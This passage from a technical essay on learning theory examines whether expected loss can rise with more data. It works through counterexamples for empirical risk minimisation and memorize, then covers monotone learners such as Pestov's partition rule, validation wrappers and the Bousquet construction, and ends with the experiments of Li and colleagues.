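Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022), in *Monotone Learning*, prove a more general version. In their proof, ERM with random tie-breaking is monotone for classes in which exactly one hypothesis is right on each possible example. The two constant rules form such a class, since every test result agrees with one rule and contradicts the other.

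Without the symmetry, breaking ties at random can itself make the loss rise. Suppose that 10% of components are of type A and 90% are of type B, and that the class has three hypotheses. One is right on type B and wrong on type A. The other two are right on type A and wrong on type B, and differ only on type C, which never occurs. The first has a risk of 0.1, and the other two each have a risk of 0.9.

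After one test, the learner picks the first hypothesis if the component was of type B and one of the other two if it was of type A. The expected risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.180. After two tests there is an 18% chance of having one component of each type, in which case all three hypotheses have the same empirical risk. A random choice among three then lands on a bad hypothesis two times in three, for an average risk of 0.633. The overall figures are:

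- both of type B: 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081
- both of type A: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009
- one of each: 0.18 × 0.633 = 0.114

The sum is 0.204, so the second test raises the expected risk by 0.024. The third lowers it to 0.122, and the fourth raises it again to 0.129.

The expected risk rises because the draw counts the two bad hypotheses separately, even though they make identical predictions on every component the engineer will encounter. If the learner gives the first hypothesis half the weight in a tie and the other two a quarter each, the expected risk after two tests is 0.180 and no longer rises at the second test. But this repair requires knowing that the difference between the two bad hypotheses never matters, which is a fact about the distribution. In a large class, a uniform draw over hypotheses favours whichever behaviour the most hypotheses share.

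### When some hypothesis is perfect

In both of these examples every hypothesis makes some mistakes. The loss can also rise with more data in realizable problems, even though each new example can only remove hypotheses from the set that fits the data.

Take two equally common types of component, and let the class contain all four ways of labelling them. Both types always fail, so the true label is 0 for each. An ERM must label the types in its sample correctly, but it can give an unseen type either label. Suppose it labels unseen types 0 when the sample size n is odd and 1 when n is even. At odd sizes its risk is zero. At even sizes it is wrong on every unseen type, and since each type is missing from the sample with probability 2⁻ⁿ, the expected risk is 2⁻ⁿ. Starting from n = 1, the expected risk is therefore 0, 0.25, 0, 0.0625, and so on.

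That tie-breaking rule is contrived, though the PAC theorem covers it like any other. A more natural rule can fail in the same way. Suppose the engineer has a list of three candidate rules and always keeps the first one that fits all the results so far. The first is wrong on 5% of components, the second is wrong on a different 30%, and the third is never wrong. The engineer uses the first rule until a test exposes its flaw, and then the second unless a test has exposed that one's flaw too. The expected risk is

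0.05 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.3 × (0.7ⁿ − 0.65ⁿ),

which is 0.0625 after one test, 0.0654 after two, 0.0634 after three and 0.0592 after four. The second test raises the loss because it may reveal a small flaw in the first rule before anything has revealed the larger flaw in the second. The engineer's choice is often not the worst rule that still fits, so it can get worse even though the highest risk among those rules never goes up.

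### The memorize rule

A learner can be monotone even if the class is not learnable. One example is memorize, a simple rule that Ben-David, Srebro and Urner described in 2011. If an input appeared in the training set, memorize returns its label from there, taking a majority vote if the input appeared several times. For any other input, it returns a default label.

Suppose first that each input's label is fixed. A new example can only replace the default with the correct answer at one input, so the risk never rises, even in a single run.

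Yet memorize is not a PAC learner on an infinite domain, because it can produce any labelling of any finite set of points and so has infinite VC dimension. Consider a million equally likely inputs whose correct label is the opposite of the default. After 1,000 examples, the rule is still wrong on at least 99.9% of them. For any sample size, a large enough set of inputs keeps the error close to 1. A cleverer rule could not learn the class either, because no class of infinite VC dimension is learnable. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem behind that result.

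Loog and colleagues call memorize monotone for any distribution under the 0–1 loss. With noisy labels, that is true only if the rule handles defaults and ties in the right way. Viering's reason is that memorize changes its decision only on points it observes, but a noisy observation can overrule a correct default. Suppose two inputs are equally likely, each has label 1 with probability 0.3, and the default is 0, which is the best prediction for both. If the rule breaks tied votes at random, its expected risk is 0.36 after one example and 0.39 after two, because the second example may fall on the other input and replace its correct default with a noisy label.

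The claim holds again if the learner tosses a coin both for inputs it has not seen and for tied votes. Its error rate on an unseen input is then one half, and more votes on that input either lower the rate or leave it unchanged. A larger sample makes more votes more likely, so the expected risk never rises.

With that correction, the conclusion that Loog and colleagues draw stands. Learnability and monotonicity can occur together, separately or not at all:

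| | Monotone learner | Learner that is not monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable class | Temperature cut-offs without faulty results, upper-end rule | Two constant rules, ties to "always fails" |
| Class that is not learnable | All labellings of an infinite set without label noise, memorize | The same class and labels, memorize with a default that alternates with the sample size |

The lower right-hand entry extends the two-type example to infinitely many inputs. If every true label is 0, the alternating default makes the risk zero at odd sample sizes and positive at even ones. The example for the upper right-hand entry comes from the 2019 open problem, which used linear regression with a limit on the slope. This problem is learnable, but the loss can still rise with more data.

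Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, remark that memorize does not really learn, and treat it as a sign that monotonicity and PAC learnability are different concepts. It is also a reason for caution about monotonicity as a goal, since a learner that ignores its data and always returns the same hypothesis has a flat curve and so satisfies the definition.

### What a bound implies about larger samples

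As the conjunctions example showed, the expected loss can't rise by more than the current bound. If the expected excess risk is above zero at one sample size, there is a later sample size beyond which it never exceeds that value.

The two constant rules show how large that size can be. Averaging over the bound distribution for two hypotheses gives an expected excess risk of at most about 2.15/√n. The learner's actual expected excess risk after one test is 0.08. The bound falls to 0.08 at about 720 tests, so from then on the engineer can be certain that the expected risk is no higher than after one test. An engineer who also knew that the two rules differ in risk by exactly 0.2 could use the same bound to be certain of this from 116 tests. Nine tests are actually enough, because the expected risk is 0.480 after one test and last exceeds that value at eight tests, when it is 0.481.

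The sample size that guarantees a loss no higher than its current level also grows as the learner improves. Because the bound shrinks like 1/√n, halving the current excess risk from 0.08 to 0.04 raises the required sample from about 720 to about 2,880. If the excess risk is already zero, no such size exists. In the example with the alternating default, the risk is zero after one test and above zero at every even sample size after that.

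Doubling the data can raise the expected risk, just as adding one example can. For the learner that breaks ties towards "always fails", the expected risk rises from 0.470 to 0.491 between three tests and six, from 0.463 to 0.473 between five and ten, and slightly between seven and 14. Bousquet and colleagues note that whenever a learner's expected loss converges to its limit from above, there is a sequence of sample sizes along which the loss never rises. But the sizes in that sequence depend on the distribution, so a user who does not know the distribution cannot tell in advance whether a particular increase in sample size will raise the loss.

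### Are the rises small and temporary?

A defender of the monotone view can accept all of this and reply that the rises hardly matter, because they come early, they are small, and more data soon reverses them. Li and colleagues describe one of their measured curves as decreasing monotonically while "showing few upward fluctuations", which suggests that they mean a general tendency rather than a strict rule. Loog and Viering report that many practitioners have told them such behaviour occurs only in rather artificial settings.

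The reply is largely right that the rises are temporary. For the two constant rules, each fall is 20% larger than the rise before it, so a single further test more than reverses the rise. But the alternation never ends, and results on the speed of learning do not exclude it. *A Theory of Universal Learning* shows that in realizable problems the learning curves of a class, with the distribution held fixed, decay at one of three rates: exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow. A rate limits how high the curve can be, but not whether it rises from one sample size to the next. The curve that runs 0, 0.25, 0, 0.0625 never goes above 2⁻ⁿ, so it decays exponentially, yet it rises at every even size.

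Whether the rises are small depends on what one compares them with. For the two constant rules, the rise is 0.048 at the second test, about 0.001 at the hundredth and about three parts in a trillion at the thousandth. The last of these is negligible next to an error rate of 40%. But the excess risk shrinks just as fast. The second test raises it by 60% and the hundredth by 24%, and the percentage rise never drops below 20%, however large the sample. The rises can therefore be ignored by someone who cares only about the total error, but they are harder to dismiss for someone paying for data to close the gap to the best rule.

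The problem that produces the largest rise also changes with the sample size. If components work with probability 0.516 instead of 0.6, the thousandth test raises the expected risk by 0.00024, or about 5% of the excess. With the alternating default and one of the two types rare, the rise at an even sample size n can reach about 0.37/n. The PAC limit on the expected risk for that class is about 2.4/n. So even a sharper bound, if it covers every ERM, must permit rises that shrink no faster than 1/n.

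For larger classes, PAC theory alone does not show that the rises are small at realistic sample sizes. With faulty test results, the bound on the expected excess risk for the conjunctions is still 0.503 after 100 examples, which leaves room for a rise of 0.1. Such a rise may well be impossible for any sensible learner, but showing this would require an argument about the learner.

To the objection that the examples are artificial, Loog and Viering answer that nobody had shown real problems to be free of such behaviour, and that even a contrived example shows a gap in our understanding of learning. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, has since reported cases in carefully curated real datasets where more data made performance worse. Some of the theoretical examples also concern ordinary methods, since linear models that minimise the squared, absolute or hinge loss can all get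 worse in expectation with more data.

Defenders of monotonicity have a stronger case for particular learners whose exact loss is known. The 2019 open problem was whether maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, is monotone when it estimates the variance of Gaussian data. Variants of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 Pro proved that it is, and Sellke and Yin checked and published the proof. The proof uses an exact formula for the expected loss, which decreases with the sample size n, and does not use a PAC bound.

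## The view that every learnable class has a monotone learner

The counterexamples to monotonicity so far all concern particular learners. A class on which ERM is not monotone may still have another learner whose expected risk never rises with more data. The question of whether such learners exist predates the 2019 open problem and first arose for a more ambitious goal than PAC learning.

### The 1996 conjecture

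In their textbook *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi called a learning rule "smart" if its expected risk never rises with the sample size, whatever the distribution. They conjectured that no universally consistent rule is smart. A rule is universally consistent if, under every distribution, its expected risk tends to the Bayes error, the lowest risk any classifier can have. PAC learning requires only a risk close to that of the best hypothesis in a given class, but the sample size needed must be fixed in advance for all distributions. A universally consistent rule may converge arbitrarily slowly, depending on the distribution.

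It is easy to design a rule that is only smart or only consistent. A rule that ignores its data is smart, because its expected risk never rises with more data. A rule that memorizes its data and tosses a coin for unseen inputs is also smart, but if temperatures vary continuously, no test input ever repeats an earlier one, and the risk stays at one half. Bousquet and colleagues describe the intuition behind the conjecture that no rule is both smart and consistent. A consistent rule must be able to approximate any function, so it has to move on to more complex hypotheses as data arrive, and each move might raise the risk for a while.

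Devroye and colleagues supported the conjecture with an example using the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point. Suppose one example in ten lies exactly at 0 and has label 1. The others have label 0 and are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. After one training example, the rule predicts that example's label everywhere. Its risk is 0.9 if the example lies at 0 and 0.1 otherwise, so the expected risk is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

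After two examples there is an 18% chance of having one of each kind. The point at 0 then decides the label of everything that lies closer to it than to the other point. That is five eighths of the interval on average, because it includes the whole of the far side. The risk in this case is 0.9 × 5/8 = 0.5625, and the expected risk is

- both at 0: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009
- both elsewhere: 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081
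- one of each: 0.18 × 0.5625 = 0.101

The sum is 0.191, so the second example makes the rule worse. The same happens whenever fewer than one example in five lies at 0. The nearest-neighbour rule is not universally consistent, because when labels are noisy its error can stay above the minimum however large the sample. But Pestov (2022), in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, points out that similar counterexamples are easy to construct for the common universally consistent rules.

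### A partition rule that refutes the conjecture

Pestov then constructs a smart, universally consistent rule, which he first announced in 2021. The rule divides the domain into cells and labels each cell by a majority vote of the training examples in it. As long as the cells stay the same, more data does not raise the expected risk. But the rule has to keep dividing its cells to approach the Bayes error, and a division can raise the risk even if the sample has grown much larger.

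Suppose 2% of the examples in a cell have label 1, and all of these lie in a small part that holds 5% of the examples, so 40% of the labels there are 1. The best prediction is 0 everywhere, with a risk of 0.02. A vote of three examples from the whole cell almost always comes out as 0, so its expected risk is 0.0211. If the rule instead separates the small part and takes a vote of nine examples there, label 1 wins that vote 27% of the time, and the expected risk over the whole cell rises to 0.0227. It takes about 180 examples to put nine in the small part, so the rule is worse with 180 examples than with three.

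Dividing a cell is risky when nearly all its labels agree. The vote in such a cell is already close to the best possible, so a division can only give some small mixed region a less reliable vote. In a cell with a substantial mixture of labels, a vote of a few examples is often wrong. If enough examples vote in each part after the division, the gain in reliability outweighs any harm from dividing.

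Pestov's rule therefore tests a cell before dividing it. At each stage it uses one new point, without its label, to propose a boundary. It then uses a block of further examples to measure the share of label 1 in each existing cell, and divides a cell only if this share lies between ε and 1 − ε, where ε shrinks from stage to stage. It takes the votes from a separate block. The rule keeps its old hypothesis between stages.

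The test can mistake a nearly uniform cell for a mixed one by chance. If label 1 has a small probability p in the cell, this error requires a fixed share of a long block to have label 1, and the probability of that is proportional to a high power of p. Pestov proves that, with long enough blocks, such errors raise the expected risk by less than the larger vote lowers it, so the expected risk never rises under any distribution. The rule may never divide a cell in which every label agrees, but dividing it would not lower the risk.

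This refuted the conjecture after 25 years but left the question open for PAC learning, because the stages have to grow very fast. Bousquet and colleagues note that Pestov gives no explicit formula for the stages' length and that the speed of convergence depends on the distribution, which is not enough for a PAC guarantee. The rule also handles only two labels.

### Wrappers that are monotone in most runs

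Before Pestov's result, Viering and colleagues tried a more practical approach with wrappers. A wrapper runs an existing learner as a subroutine and controls which of its hypotheses the user receives. The data arrive in batches. In each round, the wrapper holds out part of the new batch for validation, trains a new model on all the other data so far, and uses the held-out examples to compare it with the best model from earlier rounds. It then adds those examples to the training set.

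The simplest of Viering and colleagues' three wrappers adopts the new model if it makes no more validation errors than the old one. Another compares the models by cross-validation, which averages over several splits of the data. They found that these two wrappers may be good enough in practice to keep the expected curve monotone, but neither has a theoretical guarantee of doing so.

The third wrapper switches to the new model only if McNemar's test shows that it is significantly better. The test considers only the validation examples on which the two models disagree. If the models were equally good, each would be right on about half of these. Suppose they disagree on 20 examples and the old model is right on five. If the models were equally good, the old one would be right on five or fewer with probability 2.1%, so at a significance level α of 0.05 the wrapper switches. If the old model is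 right on six, the corresponding probability is 5.8% and the wrapper keeps the old model.

In a single run of n rounds, this wrapper guarantees with probability at least (1 − α)ⁿ that the risk never rises. With α = 0.05, that is only 13% for 40 rounds. A 95% guarantee over 40 rounds would need an α of about 0.0013, which requires much stronger evidence before each switch. Even with α = 0.05, the wrapper would keep its first model forever if each round had only four validation examples, because a new model that wins on all four has a p-value of 1/16, which is above 0.05. Viering and colleagues therefore prove consistency only on the condition that switches remain likely enough.

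The wrapper did far better in experiments than its guarantee requires. The experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, had 40 rounds with five training and 20 validation examples in each, and was repeated 100 times. Fewer than 1% of the wrapper's decisions raised the error, and its error rates were competitive with the other methods'.

*Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (Mhammedi, 2020) proves a stronger statement about single runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of its wrapper never rises from some sample size N onward. A single δ covers all these sample sizes together. Mhammedi derives an inequality that limits the gap between empirical and true risk at every sample size at once, and the wrapper changes its output only when the measured improvement is too large for that gap to explain. The method works for any loss between 0 and 1 and learns at essentially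 the same rate as the learner inside it.

Neither guarantee fully covers the expected risk. With the remaining probability δ, the risk can rise by any amount, so the expected risk can rise by as much as δ. Mhammedi reduces this possible increase to a term that shrinks quickly as the sample size grows, but does not remove it.

### Why picking the better model is not enough

Bousquet and colleagues explain why neither a larger validation set nor a stricter test can close the remaining gap.

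Suppose a learner produces a hypothesis with risk 0.2 and then, after more training, one with risk 0.3. A wrapper that used the old hypothesis at the smaller sample size must choose between the two at the larger size. If it picks the new one with probability q, its expected risk is 0.2 + 0.1q, which is higher than before unless q is zero. A test on finitely many examples can make q very small but not zero, because the worse hypothesis will always do better on some samples. The wrapper can make q zero only by never switching, which would prevent it from learning.

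Kam (2023), in *Towards a Linear-Data Monotone Wrapper Algorithm for Machine Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, shows that choosing between two fixed hypotheses by their errors on a growing validation set, with ties broken at random, is monotone. This is because each added example makes the better choice no less likely. But if the wrapper adds a new and worse hypothesis to the list, it might choose that hypothesis, so the expected risk can rise.

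An old hypothesis has a fixed risk, so keeping it does not offset the increase in risk from an occasional mistake. Bousquet and colleagues create an offset by making the output slightly worse than necessary and reducing this added risk as the sample grows.

### A pair of hypotheses and falling noise

The obvious handicap is noise. With probability η, the noise rate, the wrapper could replace its prediction with a coin toss. A coin toss is wrong half the time, so this raises the risk of any hypothesis that is wrong less often than that, but lowers the risk of any that is wrong more often. The wrapper cannot determine for certain which kind it has.

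Bousquet and colleagues therefore pair each hypothesis h with its opposite, 1 − h, which gives every point the other label. If h has risk 0.7, then 1 − h has risk 0.3. As with the two constant rules, an ERM for this pair that breaks ties at random has an expected risk that starts at one half and never rises as data is added. Noise can then only increase the expected risk, or leave it unchanged if it is exactly one half.

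Given m examples and a base learner A, the construction works as follows.

1. It cuts the sample into blocks of 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, and adds one final block of the same size as the largest. It discards any examples left over.
2. It starts with the hypothesis that A returns without data. Before each later block, it trains A on all the earlier blocks to get a candidate.
3. It compares the current hypothesis with the candidate on the new block, using the lower empirical risk in each pair. It switches only if the candidate leads by more than a margin.
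4. On the final block, of size N, it picks the member of the current pair with the lower empirical risk. With probability η = 1/(2√N), it ignores that result and picks between the two at random.

The noise affects only the output and plays no part in the comparisons. To see how it pays for mistakes, write g for the expected risk of the member that the final block picks. With noise, the expected risk of the output is

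g + η(½ − g).

When the sample grows enough to add a block, the final block goes from n examples to 4n, and the noise rate halves from 1/(2√n) to 1/(4√n). If the wrapper keeps its hypothesis, the expected risk falls by at least (½ − g)/(4√n). If it switches by mistake, the expected risk rises by at most ½ − g, since no pair has an expected risk above one half. The margin limits the probability of a mistaken switch to 1/(4√n), so mistakes raise the risk by at most (½ − g)/(4√n) on average, which the reduction in noise offsets.

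For instance, suppose g is 0.2 and the final block grows from 64 to 256 examples. The noise rate drops from 1/16 to 1/32, which lowers the expected risk from 0.2188 to 0.2094. A mistaken switch raises the risk by at most 0.3 and has a probability of at most 1/32, so mistakes add at most 0.0094 to the expected risk and cannot push it above its earlier value.

Removing noise lowers the risk and a bad switch raises it, and both changes contain the factor ½ − g. If the current hypothesis is barely better than guessing, both changes are small. Without the pairing, a candidate could have a risk close to 1, and the reduction from removing noise would not offset the increase from a bad switch.

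For more than two labels, the construction replaces the pair with a cycle. With labels 0, 1 and 2, it uses h and the two rules that shift every prediction of h by one or by two places in the cycle. As with the pair, exactly one rule is right on each example, so the average risk of the three rules is two thirds instead of one half.

### The theorem and its corollary

Bousquet and colleagues prove that, for any learner A in a classification problem with finitely many labels, the construction gives a learner M with two properties. Its expected 0–1 loss never rises, for any distribution or sample size. And for every m there is some m′ between m/30 − 1 and m for which

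E[ R(M(Sₘ)) ] ≤ E[ R(A(Sₘ′)) ] + C√(ln m / m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the distribution. In other words, M does about as well as A would do with a thirtieth of the data or more, apart from a term that tends to zero.

If A is a universally consistent rule, such as k-nearest neighbours with a suitably growing k, M is also universally consistent, which extends Pestov's result to any finite number of labels. If A is an ERM for a PAC-learnable class, both terms on the right converge to their limits at a rate that holds for every distribution. Therefore, every PAC-learnable class with finitely many labels has a monotone agnostic PAC learner.

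M is monotone whatever A is, even if A learns nothing. The PAC bound is needed only to show that M also learns. The corollary therefore does not support inferring a falling loss from a shrinking bound. It does show that nothing about a learnable problem forces a learner to get worse with more data.

M also differs from the learners Li and colleagues had in mind. It is not an ERM, and its output is random and may lie outside the class. For example, M may output the opposite of a temperature cut-off, a rule that predicts failure at low temperatures, which no hypothesis in that class does.

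The results on monotone learners differ in what they guarantee.

| Learner | What does not rise | When the guarantee holds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viering and colleagues, hypothesis test | Risk in a single run, from round to round | With probability at least (1 − α)ⁿ over n rounds | 0–1 |
| Mhammedi | Risk in a single run, from some sample size on | With probability at least 1 − δ for all later sizes together | Any bounded loss |
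| Pestov | Expected risk | Always | 0–1, two labels |
| Bousquet and colleagues | Expected risk | Always | 0–1, finitely many labels |

The lower two rows are not stronger than the upper two in every respect. With probability η, M picks at random between h and its opposite, so with a final block of 256 examples there is a 1 in 64 chance that this noise alone makes it return the wrong one. If h is perfect, its opposite is wrong on every input. Making the random choice separately for each prediction would avoid this and leave the expected risk unchanged.

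### What happens with 1,000 examples

The size of the margin matters a good deal in practice. For two labels, Bousquet and colleagues set it at

√(ln(64N)/N) + 6/√N

for a block of N examples. The version in the conference proceedings had 2/√N in place of 6/√N. A revision of November 2023 corrected a calculation in the lemma that limits the probability of a mistaken switch. The original proof treated the lowest empirical risk in a pair as if its average were the lowest true risk. The average is slightly lower, because the minimum takes advantage of luck, and the wider margin allows for the difference. The noise rate and the block sizes did not change.

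With m = 1,000, the blocks have 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples, and the final block has another 256. The construction uses these 597 examples and discards the other 403. The next step needs 2,389 examples, so the learning curve is exactly flat from 597 to 2,388 examples.

| Step begins at | Newest candidate trained on | Final block | Noise rate | Lead needed to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 4.18 |
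| 37 | 5 | 16 | 1/8 | 2.16 |
| 149 | 21 | 64 | 1/16 | 1.11 |
| 597 | 85 | 256 | 1/32 | 0.57 |
| 2,389 | 341 | 1,024 | 1/64 | 0.29 |
| 9,557 | 1,365 | 4,096 | 1/128 | 0.15 |

The lower empirical risk in a pair is never above 0.5, so no candidate can lead by more than 0.5. With the corrected margin, no switch can happen before 2,389 examples. With the original margin, the lead needed at 597 examples was 0.32, and the candidate trained on 85 examples could have been selected.

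Without data, the upper-end rule puts the engineer's cut-off at the top of the scale and predicts that every component works. If M uses this rule as its base learner, then after 1,000 tests it can still choose only between this hypothesis and its opposite. With uniform temperatures and a true cut-off of 0.5, both hypotheses have a risk of one half, while the upper-end rule on its own has an expected risk of 0.001.

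At 2,389 tests, M almost certainly switches to the candidate trained on 341 examples, and its expected risk drops to about 0.011. Most of that is noise. The upper-end rule, which is already monotone in this problem, has an expected risk of 0.0004 at that point. M's next switch takes far longer because its current hypothesis is typically wrong on less than 0.3% of temperatures, and a better one must beat it by more than the margin. With 100 million tests, M would still be using the 341-example hypothesis in more than half of runs.

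Part of this comes from constants that are larger than necessary. The term 6/√N is six times an upper bound on the average error of an empirical risk, and half that bound would be enough for two labels. The lead needed at 597 examples would then be 0.38, which a good candidate could reach. Bousquet and colleagues wanted to show that a monotone learner exists and did not try to make the constants small.

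### The price of monotonicity

M's most visible drawback is that it discards data, ignoring up to three quarters of the sample just before each new step. Kam calculates that about 85.7% of the examples it does use go to the last two blocks, which are used to compare hypotheses and pick from the pair, but not to train the newest candidate. An engineer who pays for 1,000 more tests after the first 1,000 gets exactly the same expected risk. The definition of monotonicity permits this, but it isn't what people usually mean when they say that more data helps.

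Kam also ran the wrapper on a problem with three equally common classes. The base learner converged quickly, while the wrapper was far slower on a curve that extended to 50,000 examples. The proof's limit on estimation error is 36 times as large for more than two labels as for two. Kam calculated that, with the original margin, the first switch in this problem could not happen before 38,229 examples. The corrected margin raises that minimum to 611,669.

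In another of Kam's test problems, the base learner was best at a moderate sample size and then got worse. The monotone wrapper missed the best hypothesis because it trains the base learner only on samples of size 1, 5, 21, 85, 341 and so on, and cannot accept the early candidates while the margin is still too wide. Kam suggests that a user who just wants a good hypothesis might do better to train at many sample sizes and compare all the results on one validation set at the end. This gives up the monotonicity guarantee, but it suits most users, whose aim is to find a good hypothesis.

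Bousquet and colleagues write that their result avoids non-monotone behaviour "without compromising performance". This is fair for worst-case rates in agnostic learning, where the best possible excess risk shrinks like √(d/m) for a class of VC dimension d, and M loses only a logarithmic factor. It is too generous for realizable problems, where the best rate is d/m but the noise keeps M's expected risk at or above 1/(4√N), even if the current hypothesis is perfect. Since the final block contains at most about three sevenths of the sample, this lower bound is at least about 0.38/√m. At a million examples the bound is about 0.0004, compared with 0.000001 for the upper-end rule.

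### Optimal rates and other losses

Viering and Loog saw the hypothesis-test wrapper lag behind its base learner and asked whether a monotone learner has to learn more slowly. It does not for at least one class, because the upper-end rule is monotone on realizable cut-off problems and its expected risk is at most 1/(n + 1). Bousquet and colleagues left open whether every learnable class has a monotone learner with the optimal rate, and this still seems unresolved. They also ask about classes whose learning curves fall exponentially fast for each fixed distribution. Their own construction cannot match such curves because its noise falls only like 1/√m.

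Even a wrapper with no overhead would not always reach the optimal rate in the realizable case if it used an arbitrary ERM. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) recounts that, for some classes, some ERMs need a number of examples proportional to (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, whereas the best learners avoid the ln(1/ε) factor. In the agnostic case, ERM is optimal in its dependence on d and the sample size, although *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) shows that other methods can do better under a finer analysis. A monotone learner with the best realizable rate for every class would have to build on a learner that avoids the ln(1/ε) factor, or use a different idea. An unmodified ERM might still be enough for particular classes, and Bousquet and colleagues did not know whether every learnable class has a monotone ERM.

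The argument is also limited by its loss function, because the general framework of blocks, cautious switches and falling noise applies to any bounded loss, but pairing h with 1 − h is specific to the 0–1 loss. The argument requires a small set of hypotheses around each h whose average risk does not depend on h. With two labels and the 0–1 loss, h and 1 − h form such a set because their risks always average one half.

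This fails with squared loss because a random choice between h and its opposite no longer has a fixed risk, so the noise can't balance a mistake. Suppose the true label is 0. If h predicts 0 and its opposite predicts 1, their average squared loss is 0.5, but if both predict 0.5, it is 0.25. Mhammedi's wrapper does cover bounded squared loss, but it guarantees monotonicity in most runs instead of on average.

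## What experiments against the PAC bound show

Li and colleagues used experiments to support their inference from the bound to the loss. They trained thousands of models on three problems and compared the measured errors with the bound distributions. The errors fell almost without interruption as the amount of data grew. But in two of the three problems, the chosen learner can never get worse with more data, regardless of the bound.

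### Three problems and 50 sample sizes

The first problem is the class of 59,049 conjunctions. The second is the temperature cut-off, learned with the upper-end rule. In both, some hypothesis makes no errors and the inputs are uniformly distributed. The third problem uses Ronald Fisher's 1936 measurements of iris flowers. A support vector machine (SVM) learns to tell *Iris versicolor* from *Iris virginica* by the length and width of their sepals and petals. It separates the two classes with a flat boundary and as wide a margin as it can. No flat boundary separates the two species perfectly, so this problem is agnostic. Flat boundaries in four dimensions have VC dimension 5.

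At each of 50 sample sizes, Li and colleagues drew 1,000 training samples, trained a model on each and sorted the 1,000 errors into a histogram with 100 intervals. The sample size increased in steps of 25 up to 1,250 examples for the conjunctions, and in steps of 200 up to 10,000 for the other two problems. They used the realizable bound for finite classes for the conjunctions and the VC bound for the other two problems.

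In all three problems both distributions moved towards lower errors, and the bound distribution stayed to the right of the measured one until the two began to merge. The mean measured error for the conjunctions fell in 96% of steps. Li and colleagues also report that the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions shrank. This is the average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. When one distribution lies to the right of the other at every level, this distance equals the difference between their means, so its shrinking is not separate evidence from the change in the means.

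For conjunctions and cut-offs, the position of the bound was known in advance, because both learners are ERMs and the PAC theorem covers them. Only a programming error or sampling noise could have produced a different result. The learner for iris was an SVM, which the theorem does not cover because it does not directly minimise the number of mistakes. Iris was therefore the only problem whose outcome was open.

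The iris comparison has its own weakness. The bound limits the excess risk, so Li and colleagues needed the lowest risk that any flat boundary can reach. For this they used the error of an SVM trained on the entire data set. But the data set has only 50 flowers of each species, so samples of 200 to 10,000 must repeat flowers. If each example is a random draw from the 100 flowers, a sample of 200 contains about 87 of them, and a sample of 1,000 almost always contains all of them. Models trained on samples of 1,000 or more therefore see nearly the same data as that SVM, so their error could hardly differ much from its error.

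The 4% of steps in which the conjunction error did not fall are probably noise. Each mean comes from 1,000 random samples, and when the true decrease is small, chance can reverse it. Another possible cause is a change in the target rule, because the procedure as Li and colleagues write it draws a new target each time it runs, which is once per sample size. With uniform inputs, the expected risk after 25 examples is 0.074 for a target with three requirements and below 0.008 for one with seven. The number of requirements probably stayed the same, since changing it would have made the curve jump up and down.

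### Error regions that only shrink

The upper-end rule cannot get worse in any run, because a new test can only move its cut-off down towards the true one. The conjunction learner cannot get worse either, for a similar reason.

The learner begins with a rule that contains every possible requirement, including both "yes" and "no" for each measurement, so it predicts that every component fails. Whenever it receives a working component, it deletes the requirements that component violates. Failing components don't change the rule. Suppose there are five measurements, and a component works if the first is no and the third and fifth are yes. Four of the 32 possible components work, and the initial rule is wrong on all four, a risk of 4/32, or 0.125. The first working component in the sample has yes on the second measurement and no on the fourth. The learner now requires exactly that component's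 pattern, so it is wrong on the other three working components and the risk is 0.094. The next working component has no on both the second and fourth measurements, so the learner drops its requirement on the second, and the risk falls to 0.063. Once it receives a working component with yes on the fourth, its rule is exactly right.

Every working component satisfies the true requirements, so the learner never deletes a true requirement. Its rule always consists of the true requirements and any superfluous ones it has not yet deleted. It misclassifies only working components that violate a superfluous requirement, and because it never adds a requirement, the set of such components never grows. This holds in every run and for every distribution of components.

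As with memorize, the argument does not require a learnable class. Conjunctions over an infinite list of measurements have infinite VC dimension, but the learner's region of error still shrinks the same way.

The exact learning curve does not need a PAC bound either. Sarrett and Pazzani (1989), in *Average case analysis of empirical and explanation-based learning algorithms*, derived it for a close relative of this learner whose rules can only require a feature to be present. Their method extends easily to "no" requirements. Suppose the target has k requirements out of ten measurements and the inputs are uniform. A new component works with probability 2⁻ᵏ. If the sample contained i working components, each of the 10 − k irrelevant measurements leads the learner to reject a new working component with probability 2⁻ⁱ. The expected risk is therefore

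2⁻ᵏ × E[ 1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁱ)¹⁰⁻ᵏ ],

where the average is over i, the random number of working components among the n examples. For a target with three requirements, this gives the following values.

| Examples | Exact expected risk | Mean of the bound distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.074 | 0.479 |
| 50 | 0.023 | 0.240 |
| 100 | 0.0013 | 0.120 |

The real error falls exponentially with the number of examples n, while the bound falls only as 1/n, so the ratio of the mean bound to the mean error grows from about 6 at 25 examples to more than 90 at 100. The two distributions still merge in the histogram because both approach zero, and by 1,250 examples most of each lies in the first interval, below 0.01.

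### Bounds for nested error regions

Both learners are versions of the Closure algorithm. *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth, 1990) describes this algorithm as always choosing the smallest concept that contains all the positive examples so far. It suits intersection-closed classes, in which the overlap of two concepts is also a concept. Conjunctions form such a class, because the components that satisfy two conjunctions are those that satisfy one longer conjunction. For the upper-end rule, the positive examples are the failures, and the smallest concept that contains them starts at the lowest failing temperature.

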